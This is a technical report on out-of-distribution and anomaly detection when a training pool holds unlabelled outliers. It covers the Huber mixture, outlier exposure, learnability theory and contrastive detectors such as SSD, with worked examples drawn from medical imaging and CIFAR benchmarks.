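# Out-of-distribution detection when the training pool contains unlabelled outliers

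## The problem and the terms needed to discuss it

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising inputs that do not belong to the kind of data a machine-learning model was built for. A classifier of food photographs should reject a selfie instead of labelling it as a dish, and a self-driving system should hand control to the driver when it meets an object its training didn't cover. Detectors usually learn what is normal from a large collection of examples. Most methods assume that every example in the collection is normal, but this is rarely guaranteed. If the collection contains unlabelled outliers, the detector may learn to accept inputs it should reject.

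In *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in 3D Brain MRI using Deep Learning*, Behrendt, Bengs and colleagues (2022) trained an autoencoder on scans of healthy brains. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses an input and then rebuilds it. After training on healthy scans, it rebuilds healthy anatomy well and tumours badly, so a large reconstruction error marks a scan as suspect. The researchers then replaced the clean training set with ones in which about 3, 6 or 12% of the scans showed tumours, as could happen through careless labelling. The network learned to rebuild tumours too, so their reconstruction error shrank. At 3%, the AUROC, a measure of detection quality defined below, fell from 93.46% to 88.89%.

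The share of scans labelled healthy that show disease depends on who wrote the label and what counts as disease. ChestX-ray14 is a public set of 112,120 chest films labelled by automatic text mining of radiologists' reports. In *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets*, the radiologist Oakden-Rayner (2019) reviewed 50 of its "normal" films and agreed with the label for 76% under a permissive rule and 62% under a rule closer to clinical practice. Fifty films is a small sample, and text mining is a crude way to label. Radiologists' own labels seem more accurate. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, Topff, Steltenpool and colleagues (2024) cite two studies that found relevant missed findings in 2.4% and 11.3% of films reported as normal. Their own study found them in 0.1% of all films, including abnormal ones, but counted only findings that software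 flagged and two radiologists confirmed.

Sometimes nobody has recorded whether the training images are normal. Riedenauer, Kienzle and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Source Ultrasound Benchmark Revealing the Limits of Contemporary Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection*, pooled public ultrasound images, many of them released for tasks such as measuring organs, with no statement on whether visible disease was absent. Of the 178,187 images that they could treat as normal, 6,536 came from sources whose documentation explicitly supported this. Most of the others are frames from a single collection of heart videos. Even the 6,536 may include disease that the original readers missed. Detectors trained only on normal images are often called "unsupervised", but *Exploiting Structural Consistency of Chest Anatomy for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2024) observes that such a training set implies that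 somebody has already judged each image.

### Scores, thresholds and two metrics

In-distribution (ID) data, also called inliers or normal data, come from the distribution that the model is meant to handle. Out-of-distribution (OOD) data, or outliers, come from any other distribution. Whether an input is ID or OOD therefore depends on the model. A tumour scan is OOD for a model of healthy brains but ID for a model that grades tumours. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes semantic shift, where the input belongs to a new class, from covariate shift, where the class is familiar but the input looks different, such as a sketch instead of a photograph. Most work on OOD detection targets semantic shift.

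A detector assigns each input x an OOD score s(x). In this report, a higher score means that x looks more OOD, although many papers, including Yang and colleagues' survey, use a confidence score that is higher for inputs that look more ID. The detector raises an alarm if s(x) exceeds a threshold τ and otherwise accepts x as ID.

Suppose a detector has scored ten test inputs, six of them ID and four OOD:

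| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True origin | ID | ID | ID | ID | ID | OOD | OOD | ID | OOD | OOD |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random outlier scores higher than a random inlier. Random scoring gives 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%. The table contains 6 × 4 = 24 pairs of one inlier and one outlier. The outlier scores higher in all but two of them, where the inlier scoring 8 is paired with the outliers scoring 6 and 7. AUROC is therefore 22/24, or 91.7%.

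FPR95 is the share of outliers that the detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of ID data, so lower is better. With only six inliers, accepting at least 95% means accepting all six, which puts the threshold at 8. The detector then also accepts the outliers at 6 and 7, so FPR95 is 2/4, or 50%. Without the inlier at 8, AUROC would be 100% and FPR95 would be zero. That one input lowers AUROC by about eight points and raises FPR95 by fifty, which is why papers commonly report both. Computing either metric requires test inputs known to be ID or outliers, which someone with only a contaminated pool doesn't have.

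### The mixture, and what a method knows about it

The training pool is the unlabelled data from which the detector learns, and it is contaminated if it contains unmarked outliers. The standard description of such a pool is the Huber mixture, after the statistician Peter Huber:

P_pool = (1 − π) P_in + π P_out

Here P_in is the ID distribution, P_out is the distribution of the hidden outliers, and π is the contamination rate, which papers also write as α, γ or ε. Each item in the pool is drawn independently, from P_out with probability π and from P_in otherwise. A pool of 10,000 scans with π = 0.03 therefore contains about 300 that show disease. The formula does not restrict P_out, so the outliers may be unrelated to one another or nearly identical. Outliers that appear later may also differ from those in the pool. *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats* (Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh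 and colleagues, 2022) calls the setting stationary if the later outliers have the same distribution as those in the pool, and non-stationary if they do not.

Methods differ in the information they use beyond the pool. In the pool-only setting, the detector has the contaminated pool and no data known to be clean. Contrastive learning, which trains an encoder by pulling together two altered copies of one input and pushing apart copies of different inputs, can work here because it needs no labels. The simplest policy is to train the detector on the pool as if it were clean, in the hope that outliers are few and that the network will fit the majority first. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2022) call this "Blind" training in *Latent Outlier Exposure for Anomaly Detection with Contaminated Data*. To improve on it, they treat a fixed share of the pool as anomalous during training. The user has to supply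 that share, which may differ from the true one.

A few labelled outliers can also help a detector. *Multi-Cue Anomaly Detection and Localization under Data Contamination* (2026) assumes no knowledge of π and no clean data, but adds a very small set of labelled anomalies to the pool. In a hospital, that might mean a dozen confirmed tumours alongside an unchecked archive. The requirement is modest, but someone must already have seen examples of what the detector is meant to find.

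In the clean-reference setting, the detector has a clean ID set, usually with class labels, as well as a contaminated pool. Katz-Samuels and colleagues call the pool wild data because it consists of whatever inputs a classifier receives in use, and it accumulates at almost no cost. Their training objective is to accept as few wild inputs as possible while still accepting nearly all of the clean ones and keeping the classifier accurate. It does not use a value of π. *Medix* (Abbas, Falahati and colleagues, 2025) also starts from labelled ID data and an unlabelled mixture. Results from this setting are not directly comparable with pool-only results, because the detector has been given a reliable sample of ID data, which someone had to vouch for.

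### Outlier exposure and the fault in reverse

Outlier exposure trains a detector with an extra data set whose members its collector knows or assumes to be OOD. In the common version, a classifier with K classes learns to label ID data correctly and, on the extra set, to spread its probabilities evenly. The second goal enters the training loss as the penalty

L_oe = (1/K) Σ −log p_i

where p_i is the probability that the classifier gives to class i. The penalty is smallest when every p_i equals 1/K.

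This arrangement can fail in the opposite way, when ID data get into the outlier set. The classifier then learns to be unsure about inputs it should recognise. Fukuda and Aizawa (2024), in *Taylor Outlier Exposure*, found that these stray ID images also have the strongest influence on training. A trained classifier assigns almost all of a familiar image's probability to one class and nearly none to the rest, and the −log p terms in the penalty grow without limit as p approaches zero. With ten classes, an image given a probability of 0.0001 in each of nine classes has a penalty of about 8.3, compared with a minimum of 2.3.

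Their remedy is to replace −log p by the first t terms of its Taylor series around p = 1:

(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + … + (1 − p)^t/t

(Fukuda and Aizawa print n! in the denominators, but the series for −log p has n.) The sum stays close to −log p for moderate probabilities and levels off as p approaches zero. With t = 30 it cannot exceed 4.0, and the penalty for the familiar image in the example falls to about 3.6. The gradient matters more than the value. It nearly vanishes for a very confident prediction, so the image has little influence on training, while ambiguous images keep their influence.

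In the experiments π again denotes the OOD share, but the outlier set is now supposed to be all OOD, so a low π means heavy contamination. With CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, as ID data and π = 0.05, ordinary outlier exposure had an average FPR95 of 82.28%, worse than the 74.67% of a classifier that never saw the outlier set. The truncated penalty reduced it to 61.29%. Part of this gain is unrelated to contamination, because the truncated penalty also had a lower FPR95 when the outlier set was clean (41.48% against 50.14%). On the ten-class CIFAR-10, the advantage disappeared with a clean set (4.28% against 4.31%), which fits the proposed explanation better. The best t depends on π and on the number of classes, and the researchers chose it by measuring FPR95 on validation data.

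An outlier set that contains ID data is mathematically the same as a pool of wild data. Fukuda and Aizawa built their outlier set by following Katz-Samuels and colleagues. The terms differ in the starting assumption, because "outlier set" implies that all the data is OOD, while "wild data" leaves the composition unknown.

### Two tasks, two literatures and two test designs

Someone with a contaminated pool may want to find the outliers in it or to judge inputs that arrive later. Yang and colleagues reserve the name outlier detection for the first task, in which all the observations are available from the start and "normal" means whatever the majority is. A typical use is to clean a data set before training something else on it. The second task requires a rule that generalises to inputs the detector has never processed. A method can succeed at one task and fail at the other. A flexible network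 may have memorised the pool's outliers and score them as normal, yet still give high outlier scores to new outliers of a different type. Conversely, removing most of the outliers from a pool helps future detection only if those that remain do little harm.

Two literatures study how to detect unfamiliar test data. Anomaly detection treats normal data as a single group and tests whether an input departs from it. OOD detection developed around classifiers, so the ID data usually have several labelled classes, and the system must reject OOD inputs without becoming less accurate at classifying ID ones. *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), a later survey, makes much the same distinction between having only normal samples and having labelled categories. The contaminated pool matters to both literatures. Much of the work on the pool-only setting comes from anomaly detection, because that field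 never had class labels to rely on, while the clean-reference setting is a natural fit for researchers who already have a classifier trained on labelled data.

*Beyond Clean Training Data*, which proposes a method for contaminated OOD training sets, describes a wider gap between anomaly detection and OOD detection. It holds that anomaly-detection methods are often ineffective for OOD detection, and that anomaly detection mostly uses precision and recall while OOD detection uses AUROC. The claim about metrics is doubtful, because Yang and colleagues list AUROC as standard in both fields and Behrendt and colleagues used it for their brain scans. The claim about methods is more plausible, since there is no reason to expect a technique tuned to one homogeneous class to work on a hundred classes.

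Large pretrained models have recently changed the definition of OOD. CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, can classify pictures into any categories a user types in. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) explains that, for detectors built on CLIP, an input is OOD if it belongs to none of the named classes, whatever CLIP saw in training. If the detector is used without further training, it has no training pool for outliers to contaminate. The problem returns when someone adapts the model on unlabelled images. The approach also needs class names, which are not always available. *Beyond Clean Training Data* gives the example of medical images whose only label is "normal".

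Most experiments use one of two test designs. The first treats one class of a data set as normal and the other classes as foreign. With MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the ID data might be all the threes and the OOD data the other nine digits. The experimenter repeats the test with each digit in turn. To contaminate the pool, the experimenter mixes in a chosen number of other digits, so π is known exactly. Since all the images come from one source, the detector has to rely on the shapes. For clean pools, this design has become easy on the usual image sets, where Miyai and colleagues put the performance of CLIP-based methods at around 99%.

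The other design uses one data set as ID data and another as OOD data, such as CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). It suits classifiers because the ID set keeps all its classes. But the two sets can differ in so many ways that they are easy to tell apart, and Miyai and colleagues describe a move towards harder tests that split the classes of one large data set instead. The two sets can also overlap. *Beyond Clean Training Data* cites an audit of a common pairing, with ImageNet-1k (object photographs) as ID data and Places (scenes) as OOD data. The audit found ID content in as many as 59.5% of the images used as OOD data, and a detector that correctly accepts such an image is marked wrong.

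### Hidden outliers and wrong labels

Wrong labels are another common fault in labelled data sets, and they can look similar to hidden outliers. *Iterative Learning with Open-set Noisy Labels* (2018) gives the example of a collection of images labelled "cat" or "jasmine". A cat labelled "jasmine" is closed-set noise, because its true class is one of the known ones. A zoo map labelled "cat" is open-set noise, because no label in the collection would be right for it. *Open set label noise learning with robust sample selection and margin-guided module* (2025) explicitly links this distinction to detection by treating closed-set noise as ID data and open-set noise as OOD data. Only the zoo map is a hidden outlier. The cat image can be kept if its label is corrected, but the map has to be removed or used as a negative example. In a pool with a single class, such as "healthy", closed-set noise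 cannot occur, so every wrongly labelled example is a hidden outlier.

Wrong labels on ID data also make detection worse. *A noisy elephant in the room* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2024) applied 20 OOD detectors to 396 image classifiers, most of them trained on partly wrong labels, with closed-set noise only. For a detector that scores an image by its distance to the nearest training images, AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell from 93.63% with clean labels to 90.07% with 9% of labels wrong and 86.30% with 40% wrong. Most of the detectors had trouble separating ID images that the classifier gets wrong from OOD images. The effect of wrong labels complicates experiments on contaminated pools with class labels. *Beyond Clean Training Data* gives each outlier inserted into the training set a random ID label, so any loss in detection may come from the outlier image, its false label, or both.

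## What theory says can be learned from a mixture

How much a learner can extract from a contaminated pool depends mainly on whether it also has a clean sample to compare the pool with. If it does, with enough data it can rank inputs as well as if it had labelled outliers, even without knowing π. If it has only the pool, it must assume something about what outliers look like, even with unlimited data and the exact value of π.

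### Comparing the pool with a clean sample

Let p_in, p_out and p_pool be the densities of the three distributions in the Huber mixture. Dividing the mixture formula by p_in gives

p_pool(x)/p_in(x) = (1 − π) + π · p_out(x)/p_in(x)

The ratio on the right, p_out/p_in, is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more typical x is of the outliers than of the ID data. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no detector catches more outliers at a given false-alarm rate than one that thresholds this ratio. Computing it directly would require a sample of outliers, which the learner lacks. The ratio on the left requires only the pool and the clean sample. When π is above zero, it increases linearly with the likelihood ratio, so both rank inputs in the same order.

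| p_out/p_in | 0 | 1 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p_pool/p_in when π = 0.1 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.90 |
| p_pool/p_in when π = 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.09 |

In practice, one can train an ordinary classifier to tell pool inputs from clean ones, even though most of the pool is ID. With equal numbers of each and π = 0.1, an ideal classifier would give the three inputs in the table probabilities of 47%, 50% and 66% of coming from the pool. These probabilities correctly rank the inputs by how likely they are to be outliers, but they are useless as estimates of that likelihood.

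Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010) base their theory in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection* on this identity. They stress that their approach works even for outliers in regions where ID data are common. A single outlier there looks normal, but many make the pool denser there than the clean sample. A detector that models only the clean data and flags inputs with low p_in would miss them. Such a detector is optimal only if p_out is constant wherever ID data occur, an assumption most earlier work made implicitly.

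The ranking is correct only when test outliers resemble those in the pool, which Katz-Samuels and colleagues call the stationary setting. If a new kind of outlier appears in a region where ID data sometimes occur but the pool had no outliers, p_out is zero, so the ratio takes its lowest possible value, 1 − π, and the new outlier gets the most inlier-like score possible. Where neither ID data nor pool outliers occur, the ratio is undefined, and the score depends on how the trained classifier extrapolates.

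### Why few outliers make learning harder

Real samples are finite, and here π matters a great deal. Take n clean inputs, m pool inputs and a set of classifiers with VC dimension V, a measure of how flexible the set is. Among the classifiers that flag at most about a share α of the clean inputs, choose the one that accepts the fewest pool inputs. Blanchard and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the share of outliers that this classifier misses is at most

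(smallest share achievable at false-alarm rate α) + (c/π)(ε_n + ε_m), where ε_k = √((V log k − log δ)/k)

and c is a constant. The false-alarm rate exceeds α by at most a similar term, without the factor 1/π.

The factor arises because the learner observes only the share of the pool that a classifier accepts, which is

(1 − π) × (share of inliers accepted) + π × (share of outliers missed)

If the first part stays fixed, an error of 0.01 in the observed share becomes an error of 0.01/π in the share of outliers missed. This error is 0.1 when π = 0.1 but 1 when π = 0.01, which is too large for any useful estimate of how many outliers the learner misses.

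Fewer outliers make learning harder in this setting, because the hidden outliers are the only examples of what the detector has to find. Much of the work on contaminated pools instead tries to remove them. Suppose that one region contains 1% of the ID data and half of the outliers. In a pool of 10,000 with π = 0.01, about 99 inliers and 50 outliers fall in it. The number of inliers has a standard deviation of about 10, so an excess of 50 is easy to notice. With π = 0.001 the excess is only 5, and the pool would need a million inputs for it to stand out as clearly. The theorem has the same scaling. Apart from logarithms, ε_k shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so a tenfold fall in π requires about a hundred times as much data, both clean and unlabelled. Since the theorem is an upper bound with an unspecified constant, a practitioner cannot use it to work out how many scans to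 collect.

Finding the classifier that accepts the fewest inputs is computationally intractable for neural networks. Katz-Samuels and colleagues proved a version of the theorem, their Proposition 3.1, for a smooth loss that gradient descent can reduce. It supports WOODS, their algorithm for the training objective described earlier, and the formal statement covers two ID classes. The expected loss on outliers is at most

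(best achievable loss) + (c₁/π)(ε_n + ε_m)

The losses for false alarms and for misclassified ID data exceed their limits only by multiples of ε_n, so a small π makes only outlier detection harder.

In this version, ε depends on Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a set of functions can fit random labels. Large networks can fit random labels very well, and then ε does not shrink and the bound gives no useful guarantee. Katz-Samuels and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that their training restrains the network through a penalty on large weights, a low learning rate and the need to classify ID data at the same time. This is plausible, but they explicitly offer the last restraint as a conjecture. The proposition is better evidence for the 1/π scaling than for the reliability of any particular deep detector.

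If π is exactly zero, the pool and the clean sample have the same distribution, and a classifier trained to separate them can do no better than chance. As a safeguard for users who don't know whether their pool contains outliers, Blanchard and colleagues propose adding a small number of artificial points to the pool, spread uniformly over the input space. If there are no real outliers, the classifier learns to separate clean data from the uniform points, which amounts to flagging inputs with low p_in. If there are real outliers, they increasingly outnumber the artificial points as the pool grows. The guarantee for π = 0 requires the share of artificial points to shrink slowly, while the guarantee for π > 0 requires it to shrink quickly, so the chosen rate is a compromise.

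All these results assume that the clean sample has the same distribution as the inliers in the pool. If the clean scans come from one hospital and the pool from another, a classifier may learn to tell the scanners apart. In *Learning from positive and unlabeled examples*, where the "positive" examples correspond to clean ID data, Mansouri and Ben-David (2025) calculated how much data is needed under such mismatches when a perfect classifier exists. If the clean sample contains some kinds of ID input at only a fraction r of their rate among the pool's inliers, it has to be about 1/r times as large. If its distribution may differ more freely, the total amount of data needed can grow exponentially with the number of input dimensions.

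### When the data determine π

Ranking inputs does not require knowing π, and neither does catching as many outliers as possible at a fixed false-alarm rate. Estimating how many alarms are genuine does require it, as does minimising the overall error rate. Mansouri and Ben-David show that when π is unknown and no available classifier is perfect, a learner cannot in general approach the lowest achievable error rate. The best general guarantee is that rate multiplied by the larger of π and 1 − π and divided by the smaller. If π = 0.1, the factor is 9, so when the best classifier has a 1% error rate, the learner can guarantee only about 9%, close to the 10% it would get by accepting every input.

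Estimating π from the data may be impossible even with unlimited samples. For example, a pool of 90% ID data and 10% outliers can also be described as 80% ID data and 20% "outliers", where half of these "outliers" have the ID distribution. Both descriptions give the same p_pool and p_in, so no amount of data can distinguish them. Blanchard and colleagues point out that one could even call the whole pool OOD.

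To rule this out, they require that P_out is not itself a mixture containing some share of P_in, a condition later papers call irreducibility. It means that p_out/p_in comes arbitrarily close to zero somewhere, so outliers practically never resemble some kind of ID input. The lowest value of p_pool/p_in is then 1 − π, as in the first column of the table, which gives π. Without the condition, the same calculation underestimates π. If p_out/p_in never falls below 0.5 and π = 0.1, the lowest value of p_pool/p_in is 0.95, and the estimate of π is 0.05, half the true value.

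*Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility* (Zhu, Fjeldsted and colleagues, 2023) gives real cases where the condition fails. In one, physicists use gamma-ray detectors to estimate what share of field readings comes from caesium-137, whose emission energies they can measure in a laboratory. The laboratory readings correspond to the clean sample, and background radiation to the outliers. But the background typically covers all the energies that caesium emits, so no reading is certain to come from caesium, and standard estimators overstate its share. A similar problem arises with health conditions that people of every kind under-report, such as smoking.

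Outside knowledge can replace irreducibility if it gives, for one region, the highest probability that a pool input there is ID. In the example where the lowest ratio is 0.95, suppose an expert finds that 94.7% of the pool inputs in that region are ID. Multiplying 0.947 by 0.95 gives 0.90, the correct value of 1 − π. For the gamma rays, physicists can already put a lower limit on the background at certain energies. Even a loose limit reduces the bias or leaves it unchanged.

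Irreducibility makes π identifiable, but finite samples give only a lower bound on it, which any classifier can supply. If a classifier flags 1% of clean inputs and 6% of pool inputs, then, apart from sampling error, π is at least 1 − 0.94/0.99, or about 5%. Blanchard and colleagues proved that no useful upper bound holds for all distributions unless the number of possible inputs is finite, because the outliers may be so hard to distinguish from ID data that a given sample does not reveal them. A test can therefore show that a pool contains outliers, but without further assumptions it cannot show that a pool is clean. Estimates of π converge to the true value as the samples grow, but *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning* (2021) notes that convergence can be arbitrarily slow.

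### Density in the pool-only setting

Without a clean sample, the ratio p_pool/p_in is unavailable. *An Evidence-Based Post-Hoc Adjustment Framework for Anomaly Detection Under Data Contamination* (2025) uses a common definition of an anomaly as a point in a region where the ID distribution, p_in, has low probability. A learner with only a contaminated pool estimates p_pool instead, which can differ greatly from p_in. Treating rare inputs as outliers, the obvious substitute for the ratio, can therefore be unreliable.

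Suppose that inputs are single numbers and that 95% of the pool are inliers, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The other 5% are outliers, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 4 and standard deviation 0.1. At x = 4, the centre of the outliers, the pool density is about 0.05 × 3.99 = 0.20. The inliers' contribution is 0.38 at x = 0 and falls below 0.20 when x is more than 1.13 from zero, as it is for 26% of inliers. Ranked by pool density, the centre of the outliers therefore looks more typical than about a quarter of the inliers.

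A detector that scores inputs by the exact pool density and accepts 95% of inliers also accepts 89% of these outliers, and its AUROC is about 83%. Because the density is exact, these errors are not due to estimation. A detector that used p_in would accept almost no outliers and have an AUROC of nearly 100%. A clean sample would make the problem trivial, because it would allow the ratio p_pool/p_in to be estimated, and that ratio is about 1,500 at x = 4 and 0.95 at x = 0.

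Vandermeulen and Scott (2014), in *Robust Kernel Density Estimation by Scaling and Projection in Hilbert Space*, proved that no method can recover p_in from p_pool for every ID distribution, even if it has the exact p_pool and the exact π. Suppose a pool has 90% of its data in a large central group, 5% in a small group on the left and 5% in a small group on the right. The left group could be ID and the right group outliers, or the reverse. Both cases have π = 0.05 and the same pool density, so any method must give the same answer for both and be wrong in at least one. In an archive of scans, one group might be a rare but healthy variant and the other a rare disease. The result holds even if the learner knows the exact shape of the outliers' distribution but not its location.

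Some pool-only papers state the problem more generally than this result allows. *Witnesses Explain Anomalies* (2026) requires only that π is below one half, lets P_out be arbitrary, and aims to give the highest scores to exactly the outliers. The bound on π makes the ID data the majority but doesn't help with the two small groups, so any method that succeeds must rely on a stronger property of the data.

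Low density would be an imperfect sign of an outlier even if the learner knew p_in exactly, because density depends on the coordinates that describe the data. Stretching the scale around x = 0 tenfold, for example, spreads the same inliers over ten times the length and reduces their density to a tenth. *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection* (2020) shows how to choose an invertible change of coordinates that gives each point any desired density, which can reverse the original ranking. The likelihood ratio does not have this weakness, because a change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels.

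### Assumptions that rescue learning, and what breaks them

Pool-only methods therefore need assumptions about the outliers, commonly that they are rare. When π is small, p_pool differs little from p_in overall, but it can still differ greatly in one place. The peak of a cluster of outliers depends on π divided by the cluster's width. In the example above, reducing π from 5% to 0.5% leaves the peak unchanged if the cluster also becomes ten times narrower. The effect of narrowing is much stronger in higher dimensions. In ten dimensions, a cluster ten times narrower in every direction is ten billion times denser. Near-duplicates, such as many copies of one faulty image, can therefore make this assumption insufficient even at very low contamination rates.

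Another assumption is that outliers are scattered. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) describes the usual form, in which normal data concentrate in some regions and anomalies do not. Vandermeulen and Scott make this exact by assuming that p_out is constant wherever ID data occur and no higher anywhere else. The outliers then add the same amount to the pool density everywhere ID data occur, and p_in can be recovered by dividing p_pool by 1 − π, subtracting a constant and replacing negative values with zero. The constant is chosen so that the result integrates to 1. Their estimator approximates this from samples and converges to p_in when given the correct π.

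Clustered outliers violate the assumption. In the one-dimensional example, slicing with the correct π would remove less than a tenth of the outliers' cluster, and most of what it removed would be inliers. Vandermeulen and Scott also consider the simpler policy of discarding all low-density points. This recovers p_in perfectly only if ID and OOD data never overlap and the ID density drops abruptly at its edge. If the ID density tapers off gradually, as in a normal distribution, the policy discards inliers.

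Uniform outliers would not change the ranking of ID inputs by density, since they add the same amount everywhere. A finite sample of them still distorts the density estimate. *Robust Kernel Density Estimation* (2011) illustrates this with 200 points from a two-dimensional distribution and 20 uniformly scattered outliers. The outliers alter an ordinary density estimate mainly in low-density regions, where a detector usually has to draw its boundary.

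Blind training relies instead on an assumption about the learner, that the network fits inliers first because they dominate training, while outliers keep a high loss (some papers call this inlier priority). This can help where density fails, since a dense cluster of outliers may still be hard to reconstruct or predict. But whether the assumption holds depends on the network, and it fails if the outliers are simple or very similar to each other, or if training continues until the network has memorised them. The autoencoder that learned to reconstruct tumours had begun to fail in this way.

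### Learning without any outliers

*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) studies the case where the learner has a clean ID sample and no pool. The paper defines the task as learnable if a single algorithm's risk approaches the lowest achievable risk as the ID sample grows, at a common rate for every permitted pair of ID and OOD distributions.

They found a necessary condition by considering the share α of outliers among test inputs, which the learner cannot know. The risk of any fixed detector is

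(1 − α) × (risk on ID data) + α × (risk on OOD data)

which is a straight line in α. For learning to succeed, the lowest achievable risk must also follow a straight line, from the best ID risk at α = 0 towards the best OOD risk at α = 1. Overlap between the distributions bends it. In the extreme case where ID and OOD data are identical, accepting everything gives zero ID risk and rejecting everything gives zero OOD risk, so the straight line is zero throughout. But at α = 0.5, every detector is wrong half the time. It follows that no algorithm can succeed for all distributions, unless its detectors all make the same ID-or-OOD decisions.

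Fang and colleagues proved that even when inliers and outliers do not overlap, detection with fully connected neural networks is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but a 32 × 32 colour image has 256^3072 possible values, so the guarantee is of little practical use.

They also show that if only finitely many ID distributions are possible and the inputs are bounded, learning succeeds exactly when, for each ID distribution, one detector can be nearly optimal on the ID data and on every OOD distribution that might accompany it. They argue that this condition is realistic for OOD images whose content and style both differ clearly from the ID data, and conclude that researchers should not expect a universal algorithm. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends the analysis to AUROC,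 which does not depend on α. Overlap is still a problem, because different outliers may overlap with different parts of the ID data and require different rankings.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, are more optimistic. They allow the required sample size to vary from one distribution to another. A lack of overlap is still not enough, but learning becomes possible if a gap wider than some known distance τ separates ID from OOD data, or if there is no overlap and one of the two densities is sufficiently smooth. With a gap, the detector can accept any input within τ of a training example, since no outlier can be that close to ID data. This guarantee requires a training sample free of outliers, because a single hidden outlier would make the detector accept everything within τ of it, including any similar outliers.

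These impossibility results are consistent with Blanchard and colleagues' theorem, which allows ID and OOD data to overlap. Fang and colleagues require a detector that works for every permitted outlier distribution without any examples of outliers, whereas Blanchard and colleagues seek the best detector, at a chosen false-alarm rate, for the outliers actually in the pool.

More recent theory for the clean-reference setting analyses methods that first pick suspected outliers out of the pool and then train on them. Du, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, bound the errors of both steps for their method, SAL. Abbas and colleagues analyse an idealised version of their filter, which keeps exactly as many pool inputs as there are inliers. They prove that it wrongly discards at most a share π/(1 − π) of the inliers, plus a term that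 shrinks as the pool grows. However, every filter that keeps this number of inputs satisfies the bound. In a pool with 9,000 inliers and 1,000 outliers (π = 0.1), such a filter discards 1,000 inputs, so it can lose at most 1,000 of the 9,000 inliers, or about 11%, which equals π/(1 − π). Discarding 1,000 inputs at random would lose 10% of the inliers on average.

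## How contrastive detectors score inputs and where outliers in the pool do harm

Contrastive detectors first train an encoder, a neural network that turns each input into a list of numbers called features. They then compare a new input's features with those of the pool, rather than estimating the density of raw inputs. Two influential examples, CSI (2020) and SSD (2021), assume that the pool contains no outliers. Outliers in the pool can distort the encoder, the stored examples used as a reference, or the mean and covariance that summarise those examples. Researchers have measured little of this directly, but much of it follows from the formulas.

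### Contrastive training step by step

Many contrastive detectors for images build on SimCLR, a training method that Chen, Kornblith and colleagues introduced in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020). Each training step takes a batch of N unlabelled images:

1. Alter each image at random in two different ways, by cropping it, distorting its colours and blurring it. This gives 2N altered copies.
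2. Pass each copy x_i through the encoder f to get its features, then through a small extra network g, the projection head, to get a vector z_i = g(f(x_i)).
3. Compare every pair of vectors by their cosine similarity, sim(z_i, z_j) = z_i·z_j/(‖z_i‖‖z_j‖), where ‖z‖ is the length of z. The similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.
4. Compute the loss below and adjust f and g to reduce it.

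If i and j are the two copies of one image, the loss for i is

ℓ(i, j) = −log [ exp(sim(z_i, z_j)/τ) / Σ_{k≠i} exp(sim(z_i, z_k)/τ) ]

The sum covers the other 2N − 1 copies in the batch, including j. The constant τ is the temperature and is unrelated to the alarm threshold. The batch loss is the average over all 2N copies, each paired with its partner. Chen and colleagues named this loss NT-Xent, for normalised temperature-scaled cross-entropy. Recent work usually calls it InfoNCE, as *Temperature-Free Loss Function for Contrastive Learning* (2025) points out, although the original InfoNCE loss was slightly different.

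The loss is small when the encoder can pick out a copy's partner from the rest of the batch. With N = 512, each copy has one partner and is also compared with 1,022 copies of other images. If the partner has a similarity of 1 and all the others have 0, the loss is 4.94 at τ = 0.5 but only 0.045 at τ = 0.1, so training can barely reduce it further at the lower temperature.

Each copy of another image also pushes z_i away, with a weight proportional to exp(sim/τ). The push is therefore strongest between images whose embeddings are already similar. At τ = 0.5, an image with similarity 0.8 gets about five times the weight of one with similarity 0.

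The alterations determine which shortcuts a network can use. Two crops of one photograph usually share their colours, so the network could match them by colour alone. Chen and colleagues therefore combine cropping with colour distortion.

### SSD: distance from the centre of the pool

Sehwag, Chiang and Mittal (2021), in *SSD*, train an encoder on the pool with the NT-Xent loss and then discard the projection head. They scale the features of each image to length 1, giving u = f(x)/‖f(x)‖, and compute the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of these vectors over the whole pool. The OOD score of a new image is its squared Mahalanobis distance from the mean:

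s(x) = (u − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (u − μ)

This expression measures the distance in each direction in units of the pool's own standard deviation. A small deviation in a direction where the pool hardly varies can therefore count for more than a large one in a direction where it varies a lot. Sehwag and colleagues found that the directions with the most variance, which dominate the ordinary Euclidean distance, were the least useful for telling CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100.

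With CIFAR-10 as ID data, SSD reached an AUROC of 99.6% against SVHN and 90.6% against CIFAR-100. A network trained with class labels, using the same budget and distance, matched both figures. An autoencoder had an AUROC of 2.5% against SVHN, so it almost always ranked house numbers as more normal than the kind of photographs it was trained on. SSD's AUROC fell to 69.6% when CIFAR-100 was the ID data and CIFAR-10 supplied the outliers.

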